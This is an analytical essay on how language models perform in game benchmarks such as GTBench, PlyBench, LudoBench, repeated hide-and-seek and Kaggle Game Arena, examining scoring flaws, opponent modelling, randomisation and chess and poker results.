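Against MCTS, every model scored about −1 in all four board games. In the second group, scores were close to 0 except in Liar's Dice, where they were again near −1. GPT-4 outscored MCTS in Kuhn poker.

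### What else changed with the category

The strength of the MCTS opponent probably varied between games. Duan and colleagues describe MCTS as close to optimal on the small boards, but they don't compare it with optimal play in Pig, poker or the auction. The usual form of MCTS is designed for games in which both players see everything, so it is a doubtful standard for games with bluffing and secret bids. An even score against an opponent of unknown strength may mean that both sides played well or both played badly.

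The benchmark also scores the two groups of games differently. It counts wins in all four board games, but it classes four of the six other games as non-zero-sum and adds up their rewards. A model that earns 40 points to its opponent's 60 in every negotiation scores −0.2, although it does worse every time. It would score −1 only if it earned nothing. The other two games counted wins, and in one of them, Liar's Dice, the models scored about −1.

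In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a score near 0 was almost guaranteed. Tit-for-tat returns each betrayal in the next round, so the two sides' betrayal counts can differ by at most one. Their total scores therefore stay close however well or badly the model plays.

Kuhn poker has a different problem, because counting wins ignores how much each player won. Suppose both players put in one chip, a bet costs one more, and a reckless player always bets and always calls. The opponent's best reply is to fold the jack and otherwise stay in. The opponent then wins two chips with the king, loses one with the jack and breaks even on average with the queen, for an average profit of (2 − 1 + 0)/3, or a third of a chip per match. But it wins only half the matches, because it wins all of those with the king, none with the jack and half with the queen. The reckless player therefore gets a GTBench score of 0 despite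 losing chips on average.

Duan and colleagues attribute the exception to Liar's Dice having very little randomness, which they say makes it resemble a game with everything in view. But Kuhn poker has even less randomness, with six possible deals compared with 36 possible rolls in Liar's Dice when each player has one die. If having so little randomness made the models lose, they should have lost at Kuhn poker too.

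As the first section noted, Pig is the only one of these games in which a player faces chance with everything in view.

### The same opponent for both groups

Duan and colleagues also had the models play against GPT-3.5, which gives both groups the same opponent, although GPT-3.5 may be better at some games than at others. GPT-4 averaged 0.09 in the deterministic games and 0.15 in the rest. If we treat every match as a win or a loss between nearly equal players, the score from 50 matches has a standard error of 2 × 0.5/√50, or about 0.14. Averaging over four board games reduces this to 0.07, and averaging over six other games reduces it to 0.06. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

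√(0.07² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.09,

which is larger than the gap of 0.06 itself.

Most of the contrast between the two groups disappeared when the opponent stayed the same. The average gap across the seven models in this comparison was 0.05, whereas against MCTS it had been close to a full point in most games. Six of the models did better in the second group, by between 0.01 and 0.21, while a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worse by 0.27.

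But the models of 2024 really were bad at board games. Duan and colleagues went through 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand. In 45% of the errors, the model had a reasonable plan but chose a move that didn't carry it out. In 33%, it missed an immediate win or loss. In one tic-tac-toe example, the opponent had two marks in a column with the third square open, and the model marked a corner to start its own line instead of blocking. Missing a threat like this loses at once on a small board, but few decisions in Pig affect the result as much.

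### How much skill can show in Pig

The first player to bank 100 points in Pig wins, and a roll of 1 ends the turn and wipes out any points not yet banked. With t points at stake, another roll adds 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points or loses all t, each with probability 1/6. The average change is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − t/6 = (20 − t)/6.

Rolling therefore raises the average when t is below 20. *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (2018) gives the same rule for maximizing the expected score from a single turn, which is to roll until the total reaches 20 or more.

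Players sometimes have to break this rule to win. Math Tourist's *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) describes a player who has 78 points banked and 20 more at stake, while the opponent has 99. If the player holds, the opponent wins with any roll except a 1, and even after a 1, the player still needs to roll a 2 or higher. Holding therefore wins only 1/7 of the time (about 14%), while rolling again wins immediately with probability 5/6 (about 83%).

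Todd Neller and Clifton Presser published the optimal policy for Pig in 2004. They calculated it with value iteration, which starts with rough estimates of the chance of winning from every position and improves them repeatedly until they stop changing. Holding at 20 is close to optimal while both scores are low. A player who is far behind should take more risks, and when either player is close to 100, it is best to try to win on the current turn. In between, the best stopping point varies irregularly with both scores. *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig* (Neller and Presser, 2010) describes optimal play as too complex for people to memorise, but gives a simple rule based on three whole numbers that comes close to it.

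Despite its complexity, optimal play has a surprisingly small advantage over always holding at 20. According to Math Tourist, an optimal player wins 58.7% of games against that simpler strategy when going first and 52.2% when going second. With alternating starts, this averages about 55.5%, which is a GTBench score of 0.11. Over 50 matches, a perfect player would fail to win more than half about a quarter of the time. Detecting its advantage reliably would take about 660 matches, by the method in the first section.

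The result is similar in a related dice game. *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (2009) compares optimal play with a strategy that comes from the solo version and ignores the opponent's score. The optimal player won 52% of ten million simulated games.

Pig can still reveal a very bad player. A player who never holds needs about 25 rolls in a row without a 1 to win, which happens about 1% of the time. But against a player who holds at around 20 points in a turn, even a perfect opponent has only a small advantage. A GTBench score near 0 in Pig therefore shows that a model avoids gross errors, but it may not show any skill beyond that.

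### Newer models in three board games

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) extended GTBench into a benchmark called PlyBench. They tested nine newer models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. The models played against a random player and MCTS. In the two smaller games, tic-tac-toe and Nim, they also played against a perfect player that uses minimax and chooses at random between equally good moves. Most of the models used their high reasoning setting.

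GTBench's version of Nim starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. A player removes any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses. Good players write the pile sizes in binary, here 001, 011, 101 and 111, and count the ones in each column. A player who leaves an even number in every column can force a win, except that the rule changes near the end, when no pile has more than one stone. The starting position already has even columns, so the second player can force a win. Against a perfect opponent, a player who alternates between starting first and second can therefore win at most 50 of 100 games.

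These are the results of the three strongest models and of GPT-5 nano, one of the smallest:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe against perfect play (100 games) | Nim against perfect play (100 games) | Nim against MCTS (100 games) | Connect Four against MCTS (10 games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96 draws | 50 wins | 86 wins | 0 wins |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 draws | 50 wins | 100 wins | 0 wins |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 draws | 50 wins | 94 wins | 0 wins |
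| GPT-5 nano | 76 draws | 44 wins | 72 wins | – |

The three strongest models played Nim perfectly against the perfect player, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also played tic-tac-toe perfectly. In 2024, every model lost almost every game of Nim to MCTS with 1,000 simulations. In PlyBench, the nine models each won between 68 and 100 games out of 100 against MCTS with the same number of simulations, which corresponds to GTBench scores from 0.36 to 1.

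The Nim results also show that MCTS, which had been beating the models of 2024 at Nim, was weaker than Duan and colleagues had assumed. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 50 games in which MCTS moved second and could have forced a win. With 1,000 simulations, MCTS makes frequent mistakes in Nim, where a player has more moves to choose from than in most tic-tac-toe positions.

Newer models probably improved partly because they can calculate at length before they move. Duan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In PlyBench, GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting used about 350 tokens per move in tic-tac-toe and chose an optimal move in 76% of the positions where the choice mattered. At the high setting, it used about 1,900 tokens per move and chose an optimal move in 92% of them.

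In Connect Four, the three strongest models each won all 10 games against the random player and lost all 10 against MCTS, which had 5,000 simulations in this game. Ten losses in 10 games are consistent with a true win rate of up to 28%. Combined, the three models lost all 30 games against MCTS, so their average win rate against it is unlikely to be much above 10%.

The models also lost quickly, after an average of 10.3 of their own moves, and GLM-5.2 lost after 6.2. With perfect play by both sides, Connect Four lasts 41 moves, about 20 for each player. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models go wrong in the opening, before the position becomes complicated. A player who loses after six moves has probably overlooked a simple threat, much as GPT-4 did in tic-tac-toe.

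Nim, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are all deterministic games with no hidden information, yet the same models were perfect at one and lost every game of another. Optimal play in Nim follows a short arithmetic rule, and tic-tac-toe has few positions, whereas Connect Four requires players to search many continuations and keep track of a 42-square board. These differences explain the results better than the category the games share.

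The Connect Four losses by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may already be out of date, because PlyBench has no results for the newer models that nearly solved ARC-AGI-3.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

A model may play tic-tac-toe well because its training data covered every common position. To test this, Rada and Lisý rewrote the rules without changing the underlying game, so that every position and move had an exact counterpart in the original.

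The version closest to ordinary tic-tac-toe replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name. In the second, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A third version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. In the last, players claim jumps of different lengths and try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

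This table shows how often models chose an optimal move, in percent:

| Model | Standard | New symbols | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
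| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rada and Lisý counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe, a sign that the models recognised the game. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell from 92% when the target was 15 to 26% when it was 30, but the model chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time with both targets. This suggests that it was not only looking up familiar boards, which should have made it play much worse when it didn't recognise the game. Models also wrote more when the disguise was harder. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in the standard game and 3,600 in the river story, which suggests that it was working out the position.

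Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguise leaves performance largely unaffected and that the remaining mistakes come from reasoning about the position rather than from faulty memory. The first claim is too strong for Flash Lite and Qwen, whose error rates rose from about 5% to nearly 30% in the river story. These increases don't prove that the models had relied on memory, because the story may be easier to misunderstand.

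Good play in a disguised game also doesn't prove that a model is reasoning rather than remembering, because it may recognise the game without naming it, and the magic square is itself a famous puzzle. Several models played better with a total of 15 than on the ordinary board, perhaps because finding a threat takes only a subtraction. Most models also kept playing well in disguised Nim, but they usually identified the game and could then use the known rule. A new game of similar size, with no published strategy, would separate memory from reasoning better. The disguises do show that good play doesn't depend simply on seeing a familiar board.

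### Scoring moves instead of matches

The percentages in the table are an alternative to win rates. PlyBench counts a move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it, and leaves out positions where every legal move is equally good. Scoring moves gives more information per game than scoring results, since 100 games of tic-tac-toe yield roughly 200 scored decisions. It also separates a player's mistakes from the opponent's, because a good move still counts as good in a lost game.

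Rada and Lisý used the same idea to help a model learn. After each game, their system, REAPER, has the model judge each of its moves and store these judgements for later games. It periodically condenses them into about twenty general rules. They compared it with a simpler system that gave every move in a game the same credit based on the final result. With GPT-5 nano against the perfect player, the share of drawn games rose from 81.8% to 86.8%. Most of the gain came from the rules, since the judgements alone reached 82.6%.

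As in the stone duel, minimax cannot rank the moves from a losing position, so PlyBench ignores them. Choosing well among them is still an important skill, because some work better than others against a fallible opponent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both won every winnable game against perfect play. When they started from the losing side against MCTS, Gemini won all 50 games, while GPT-5.4 won only about 36 of 50, assuming it again made no mistakes from the winning side. Gemini may have chosen moves that were harder to answer, or its moves may have happened to exploit weaknesses in MCTS.

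The measure also counts all mistakes equally. This matters little in tic-tac-toe, because almost any mistake against a perfect player loses the game. In longer games, bad moves can range from nearly harmless to immediately losing.

### Ludo and the weakness of a heuristic reference

Scoring individual moves is harder when a game has dice and is too large to solve. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) attempts it for Ludo, a race game for two to four players. Each player has four pieces, needs to roll a 6 to bring one onto the board, and can capture an opposing piece by landing on it, which sends it back to the start. A piece needs an exact roll to finish. The benchmark has 480 handmade positions, about a third of them with two players. Each position presents a choice between aims, such as capturing a piece and finishing one. The model receives the position and the roll and picks one piece to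 move.

Jain and Kumar compared the models' answers with those of a program that looks two moves ahead with expectiminimax and then scores the position with a formula, because no perfect Ludo player is known. Each of the six models agreed with the program in only 40% to 46% of positions, so Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of the models' decisions were strategically suboptimal. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, were small or already old when the benchmark appeared in April 2026.

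The conclusion depends on the program being right, and there isn't much evidence that it is. It won 59% of 200 games against a greedy player that looks only one move ahead, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 66%. In some positions, these two players make opposite choices. This table gives four types of choice, with the percentage of positions in which each player took the option that the reference program prefers:

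| Preferred option | Reference | Greedy player | Random player | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a piece instead of capturing | 100 | 0 | 53 | 88 | 0 |
| Bring out a new piece after a 6 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 5 | 88 |
| Capture instead of moving to safety | 98 | 100 | 63 | 66 | 10 |
| Capture instead of entering the home stretch | 98 | 100 | 35 | 20 | 72 |
| Average | 99 | 75 | 57 | 45 | 43 |

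When the reference program can either finish a piece or capture one, it always finishes, largely because of how the formula scores the two moves. In a two-player game, a finished piece is worth 0.20. A capture is worth 0.05 for sending the piece back, plus 0.0025 for each square the piece had travelled, which totals less than 0.18 even after 51 squares. Jain and Kumar set these weights by hand. If they had valued a finished piece at 0.15, the program might have captured in some of the same positions, and a model that captured would have received credit for it.

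In these four types of position, a random player took the preferred option 57% of the time on average, more often than five of the six models did. The sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 59%, but only after Jain and Kumar excluded its illegal moves, which it made in about 40% of all positions. The models still had consistent preferences, which differed from the program's. DeepSeek-Chat never finished a piece when it could capture, and Haiku hardly ever brought out a new piece. The benchmark doesn't show whose preferences win more games, because Jain and Kumar did not have the models play complete games.

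In a more informative comparison, which needs no reference player, Jain and Kumar showed the models each position twice, once with a note that an opponent had captured one of their pieces earlier. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of these pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, while the other four models changed theirs in 6% or fewer. Some of the changes may be reactions to the added text rather than to the capture, since there was no neutral note for comparison.

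Rollouts, which backgammon experts use to compare moves, would be a better way to judge the disputed positions. The players in the rollouts would have to be reasonably strong, but the result would depend less on one set of weights. Rollouts would also show how much a wrong choice lowers a player's expected score.

For Pig, even rollouts are unnecessary, because the exact chance of winning is known for every position. An experimenter could give a model a range of scores and turn totals, ask whether it would roll or hold, and subtract its chance of winning after that choice from the highest chance available. Holding in the 78-to-99 example would lower the chance of winning by at least 69 percentage points, while holding at 19 in the first turn lowers the player's expected score by only a sixth of a point. A test that counts right and wrong answers would treat the two mistakes as equal.

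## Repeated hide-and-seek: does a model predict its opponent?

In GTBench's board games, a player can find the best move from the position alone. Minimax needs no model of the particular opponent, and a minimax player still benefits when the opponent makes a mistake. In hide-and-seek, the best choice depends on what the opponent chooses. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests language models on this game in matches of 50 rounds. In each round, both players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse.

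Suppose the seeker chooses 1 with probability p and the hider chooses 1 with probability q. The choices match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the seeker's average payoff per round is

2·[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p is one half, this is 0 for every q. A player who tosses a fair coin in each round, which is the minimax strategy for this game, therefore averages 0 against any opponent, weak or strong. To average more than 0, a player has to exploit a pattern in the opponent's choices, and doing so may create a pattern in the player's own choices that the opponent can exploit.

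We therefore can't tell from a score near 0 whether a player modelled its opponent. Scores also vary by chance. A coin-tosser's total over 50 rounds has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Most of Xie and colleagues' live results are averages of 20 matches. A coin-tosser's average over that many matches has a standard error of about 1.6, so it would usually fall between −3 and +3.

### Habits and learners

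This kind of test comes from *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), in which people played against programs that learn. People were told either that they were playing hide-and-seek against other players or that they were choosing between two slot machines. They beat the more sophisticated programs when they believed they had an opponent, and lost to them when they believed they were gambling. The feedback was the same in both cases, so whether people thought there was a mind to predict affected how well they played.

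Xie and colleagues used six opponents. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend.

| Opponent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Biased random | favours one option by a fixed amount |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss |
| Q-learning | favours the option that has earned more |
| ToM0 | estimates how often the other player picks each option and plays the best reply |
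| ToM1 | assumes that it faces a ToM0 player and predicts what that player will do |
| ToM2 | allows for both ToM0 and ToM1 players and learns which it faces |

During normal play, the models did not know which opponent they had.

Even a high score doesn't prove that a player modelled its opponent. A seeker who alternates between 0 and 1 wins every round after the first against a hider playing win-stay/lose-shift. After a win, the hider repeats its choice, which differed from the seeker's. After a loss, it switches away from the choice they shared. In both cases it moves to or stays on the option the seeker did not just pick, so the seeker should always switch. The same strategy works for a hider facing a win-stay/lose-shift seeker. In one role, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B earned exactly 48 points in each of 20 matches against win-stay/lose-shift, the same score as a player who loses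 the first round and then alternates.

Against ToM2, the same model averaged −13.0 points as seeker and −16.1 as hider. Tossing a coin would have scored much better, so ToM2 must have found patterns in the model's play. The much smaller 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost less, averaging −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider.

### Prediction and response

Xie and colleagues divide each decision into a chain of history, forecast, best response, action, and payoff. The player uses the earlier rounds to forecast how likely the opponent is to choose 1. A seeker should choose the opponent's more likely option, and a hider should choose the other one. The resulting action and payoff become part of the history for the next round. Because the opponents are programs, the experimenters know the true probability of each move. For the ToM opponents, they also know the belief behind the move, which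 is the probability that the opponent assigns to the model's next choice.

A model can predict its opponent's move and still fail to play the move that beats it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had older models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, but scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play. Random play would have fallen 1 point short per round, while a simple program that learned by trial and error which move scored best fell only 0.08 short.

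In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to act on its own predictions when it played as seeker. Before any fine-tuning, the action it called best was the right response to its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. In both roles, it seems to have favoured the opposite of the move it predicted, which is right only for the hider.

A player can also choose well with a poor forecast. Suppose the hider chooses 1 with probability 0.6. A seeker who forecasts 0.95 still makes the best choice, although a forecast of 0.5 would be closer to the truth. Some games also have one action that is good against most opponents. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model identified a randomly playing opponent only 26% of the time but had an 87% probability of acting optimally against it, because always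 defecting was a safe response to uncertainty.

### GPT-5.4 with and without the opponent's beliefs

To test forecasts separately from payoffs, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 recorded ten-round matches against the three ToM opponents. The main results below exclude each match's first round. Errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Information beyond the moves | Measure | GPT-5.4 | Comparison |
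|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules | forecasts within 0.001 of the truth | 52 of 54 | – |
| None | error in reported beliefs | 0.0272 | 0.0126 for always guessing 0.5 |
| None | error in forecasts | 0.0591 | 0.0192 for a trained predictor |
| Its own estimate of the opponent's belief | best action chosen | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 50% for a coin |
| The opponent's true belief | best action chosen | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 50% for a coin |

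When GPT-5.4 had the rules, it could calculate the opponent's moves almost perfectly. The two missing forecasts came from one run that stopped early.

Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5. The opponents' beliefs usually stayed fairly close to 0.5, so that guess is hard to beat, and a player who reads too much into a few rounds does worse. When it played seeker against ToM2, its forecasts of the opponent's moves were also worse than a constant guess. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief along with its forecast lowered the forecast error from 0.0636 to 0.0591, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

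GPT-5.4 had at most nine earlier rounds to learn from. The trained predictor did much better with the same histories, so they contained useful information. However, the predictor had also trained on other matches with these opponents.

Supplying the opponent's true belief raised the share of best actions from 66.7% to 96.3% and cut the forecast error from 0.0432 to 0.0148. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the model's own estimates did, so the gain came from the content of the beliefs and not just from having a number in the prompt. However, using the belief is simple, because in both roles the model only has to do the opposite of what its opponent expects. A hider who expects the seeker to choose 1 will choose 0, so the seeker should choose 0. A seeker who expects the hider to choose 1 will choose 1, so the hider should choose 0.

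In a separate test, GPT-5.4 chose the best reply to its own forecast in all 54 decisions. It was weaker at inferring the opponent's belief from the moves.

The comparison of supplied beliefs uses only six matches, one for each combination of role and ToM opponent. Decisions within a match are related, so the 54 decisions provide less evidence than 54 independent trials would. Xie and colleagues also used development data rather than a held-out test set. Because the histories were fixed, the results don't show how many points the better choices would earn against an opponent who reacts to them.

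### Higher scores without accurate beliefs

Fine-tuning can raise payoffs more easily than it improves beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from earlier matches, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. The model's average score against ToM2 rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider.

Both new scores are within the range of a coin-tosser, so the model may have become harder to predict without becoming better at predicting. The training could have caused this because the opponents' moves were partly random, which would teach a model to give both options a substantial probability. But the fine-tuned model was not a true coin-tosser, because it lost an average of 14.7 points per match as hider against GPT-5.4.

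A second version learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing, and it also scored better in both roles. On six recorded matches, however, it was less accurate than a constant guess. Its error was 0.131 in forecasting moves, compared with 0.052 for the guess, and 0.0161 in reporting beliefs, compared with 0.0105. Further training with the opponents' beliefs among the correct answers reduced the belief error only to about 0.015. These tests used a different answer format from live play, which may have made the model look worse.

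Training directly on the opponent's move probabilities worked much better, but only when the prompt described the opponent. Qwen's forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant guess's 0.059. On a later set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples lowered the error in matches without one to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model trained for equally long with the description always present. The forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but worsened for ToM0. Xie and colleagues have not tested whether this model earns more in live play.

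Prompting can also raise scores without accurate predictions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Three models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated their choices. When the prompt asked for a prediction of the employer's choice first, all three earned more:

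| Model | Average payoff, normal prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |

DeepSeek changed its choice in only 0.4% of rounds with the normal prompt, but in 39% when it predicted first. The prediction prompt probably helped partly by reducing this repetition, since only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance.

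### Can a language model toss a coin?

A model that chose at random would at least avoid losing to a good predictor. Language models have had trouble doing this, even though they pick their words with some randomness. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. In a version of matching pennies, which has the same structure as hide-and-seek, they worked out the right probabilities but did not follow them. In 2024, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* had reported a similar gap between what models worked out and how they played.

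The training that turns a model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares models before and after this training in rock-paper-scissors, against a program that is given the model's move probabilities. Every assistant model had some rounds in which it was more predictable than the models without this training were in any round.

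Newer models still have the problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the instructions gave two options unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely one, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies.

The models behaved differently when they could see their earlier choices. When they had to make ten choices with equal odds, five of the six models switched between the options 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, but a fair coin would produce that split in only about 25% of sequences (C(10,5)/2¹⁰). Alternating like this would beat win-stay/lose-shift but lose to an opponent that noticed the pattern.

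Access to a random number generator almost completely fixed the problem when the instructions stated the probabilities. In a game, the model also has to choose the right probabilities and decide to use the generator. Foster used a version of matching pennies with these prizes, where k is 2, 4 or 8:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
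| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between the two options. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. Because k appears only in Row's prize, raising it leaves p at 1/2 but lowers Column's probability of playing Left, which must be 1/k to keep Row indifferent.

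Without the generator, all six models responded to their own prize. When k was 8, they played Top in at least 95% of replies, as 96% of people did in an earlier experiment. A Column player who knew this could earn nearly 2 by always playing Right, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. In some replies, models calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single choice because they had to pick one.

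With the generator available, Haiku and Luna came close enough to equilibrium that Foster found no clear way to exploit them. Against the other four models, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of its decisions when k was 2, but in only 7% when k was higher.

### Signs of real prediction

Other games provide better evidence that recent models can predict an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with fixed habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. None did much better than chance against the most complex of these programs.

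Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that reproduced the players' choices. The program for people counted how often the opponent had made each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the program for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. None of the programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent was also predicting the player. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses, because a program can reproduce a model's choices without working the way the model does.

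Sohail and colleagues did test opponents that reason about the player. GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels, similar to ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2. It outscored people at every level, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell. A random player would average 0 at all three levels, so random play cannot explain this result.

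GPT-5's success doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.4's inaccurate belief reports. GPT-5 could observe up to 39 earlier rounds instead of nine, and it only had to choose a good move, not state an accurate probability.

### Watching a game instead of playing

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, removed the need to choose a move at all. Models watched two programs play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and tried to name both players' strategies from a list of 19. A random guess would get both right about 0.3% of the time. These are the percentages of rounds in which each model did so:

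| Model | Rock-biased player against constant paper | Two players with fixed biases | A player who reacts to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5 | 41.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o3's 57.5% may be close to the best possible. The rock-biased player chose rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, while other strategies on the list chose rock half the time and the other moves a third and a sixth of the time. The models could see only the last 50 rounds. With so few, even a perfect observer would identify the rock-biased player only about 50% to 60% of the time.

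Each pairing had only one run, and successive answers were based on mostly the same rounds, so the 200 answers are far from independent. The near-zero scores in the last column suggest that the models counted moves without checking how one player's move depended on the other's. But Wang and Liu describe the non-reacting player in that pairing as random in one place and as favouring paper in another, so some of the failures may come from an unclear answer key.

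## Kaggle Game Arena: chess and poker among frontier models

Experimenters can calculate the best reply to every move when a language model plays hide-and-seek against a program, but not when it plays another language model, because nobody knows either model's strategy. The results then show only which model did better. Kaggle Game Arena ranks leading models by having them play each other. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, opened it in August 2025 with a chess exhibition, announced in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. In February 2026 they added two-player poker and Werewolf, an eight-player game of hidden roles that falls outside the categories compared here. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents chess as a test of reasoning and planning, and poker as a test of managing risk.

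### How the models play

In the chess contest described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the position and all the moves so far as text, but no list of legal moves, and replies with one move. If the move is illegal, the model is told only that, and it loses the game after four illegal attempts in one turn. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, although Google had planned more than a hundred. A Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for expected scores as Elo, fits ratings to all the results at once. The weakest model's rating is set to zero, so the ratings are not comparable with human chess ratings.

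The weakest models often needed more than five retries per game, while the two Gemini 3 models averaged fewer than 0.2. The chess ratings therefore partly measure how well a model keeps track of the board. Models also kept choosing the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament with games starting from 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

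The poker game is no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets). A model that makes an illegal action gets one more try. If that is illegal too, the software checks for it, or folds if there is a bet to call.

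Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, in episodes of 100. During an episode, a model can read the record of every earlier hand, including the opponent's private cards, which players in ordinary poker often don't see. This gives the model more information to use if it tries to predict the opponent. The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands.

### The results of February 2026

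These are the scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 (1,217 to 1,428) | −15 (−19 to −11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 (1,205 to 1,405) | 5 (0 to 12) |
| o3 | 1,009 (928 to 1,107) | 30 (22 to 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849 to 1,018) | 47 (40 to 54) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701 to 868) | 27 (15 to 39) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (556 to 725) | −19 (−27 to −10) |
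| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425 to 603) | −95 (−103 to −87) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163 to 323) | 18 (12 to 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124 to 277) | 13 (6 to 20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50 to 211) | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 (−18 to −2) |

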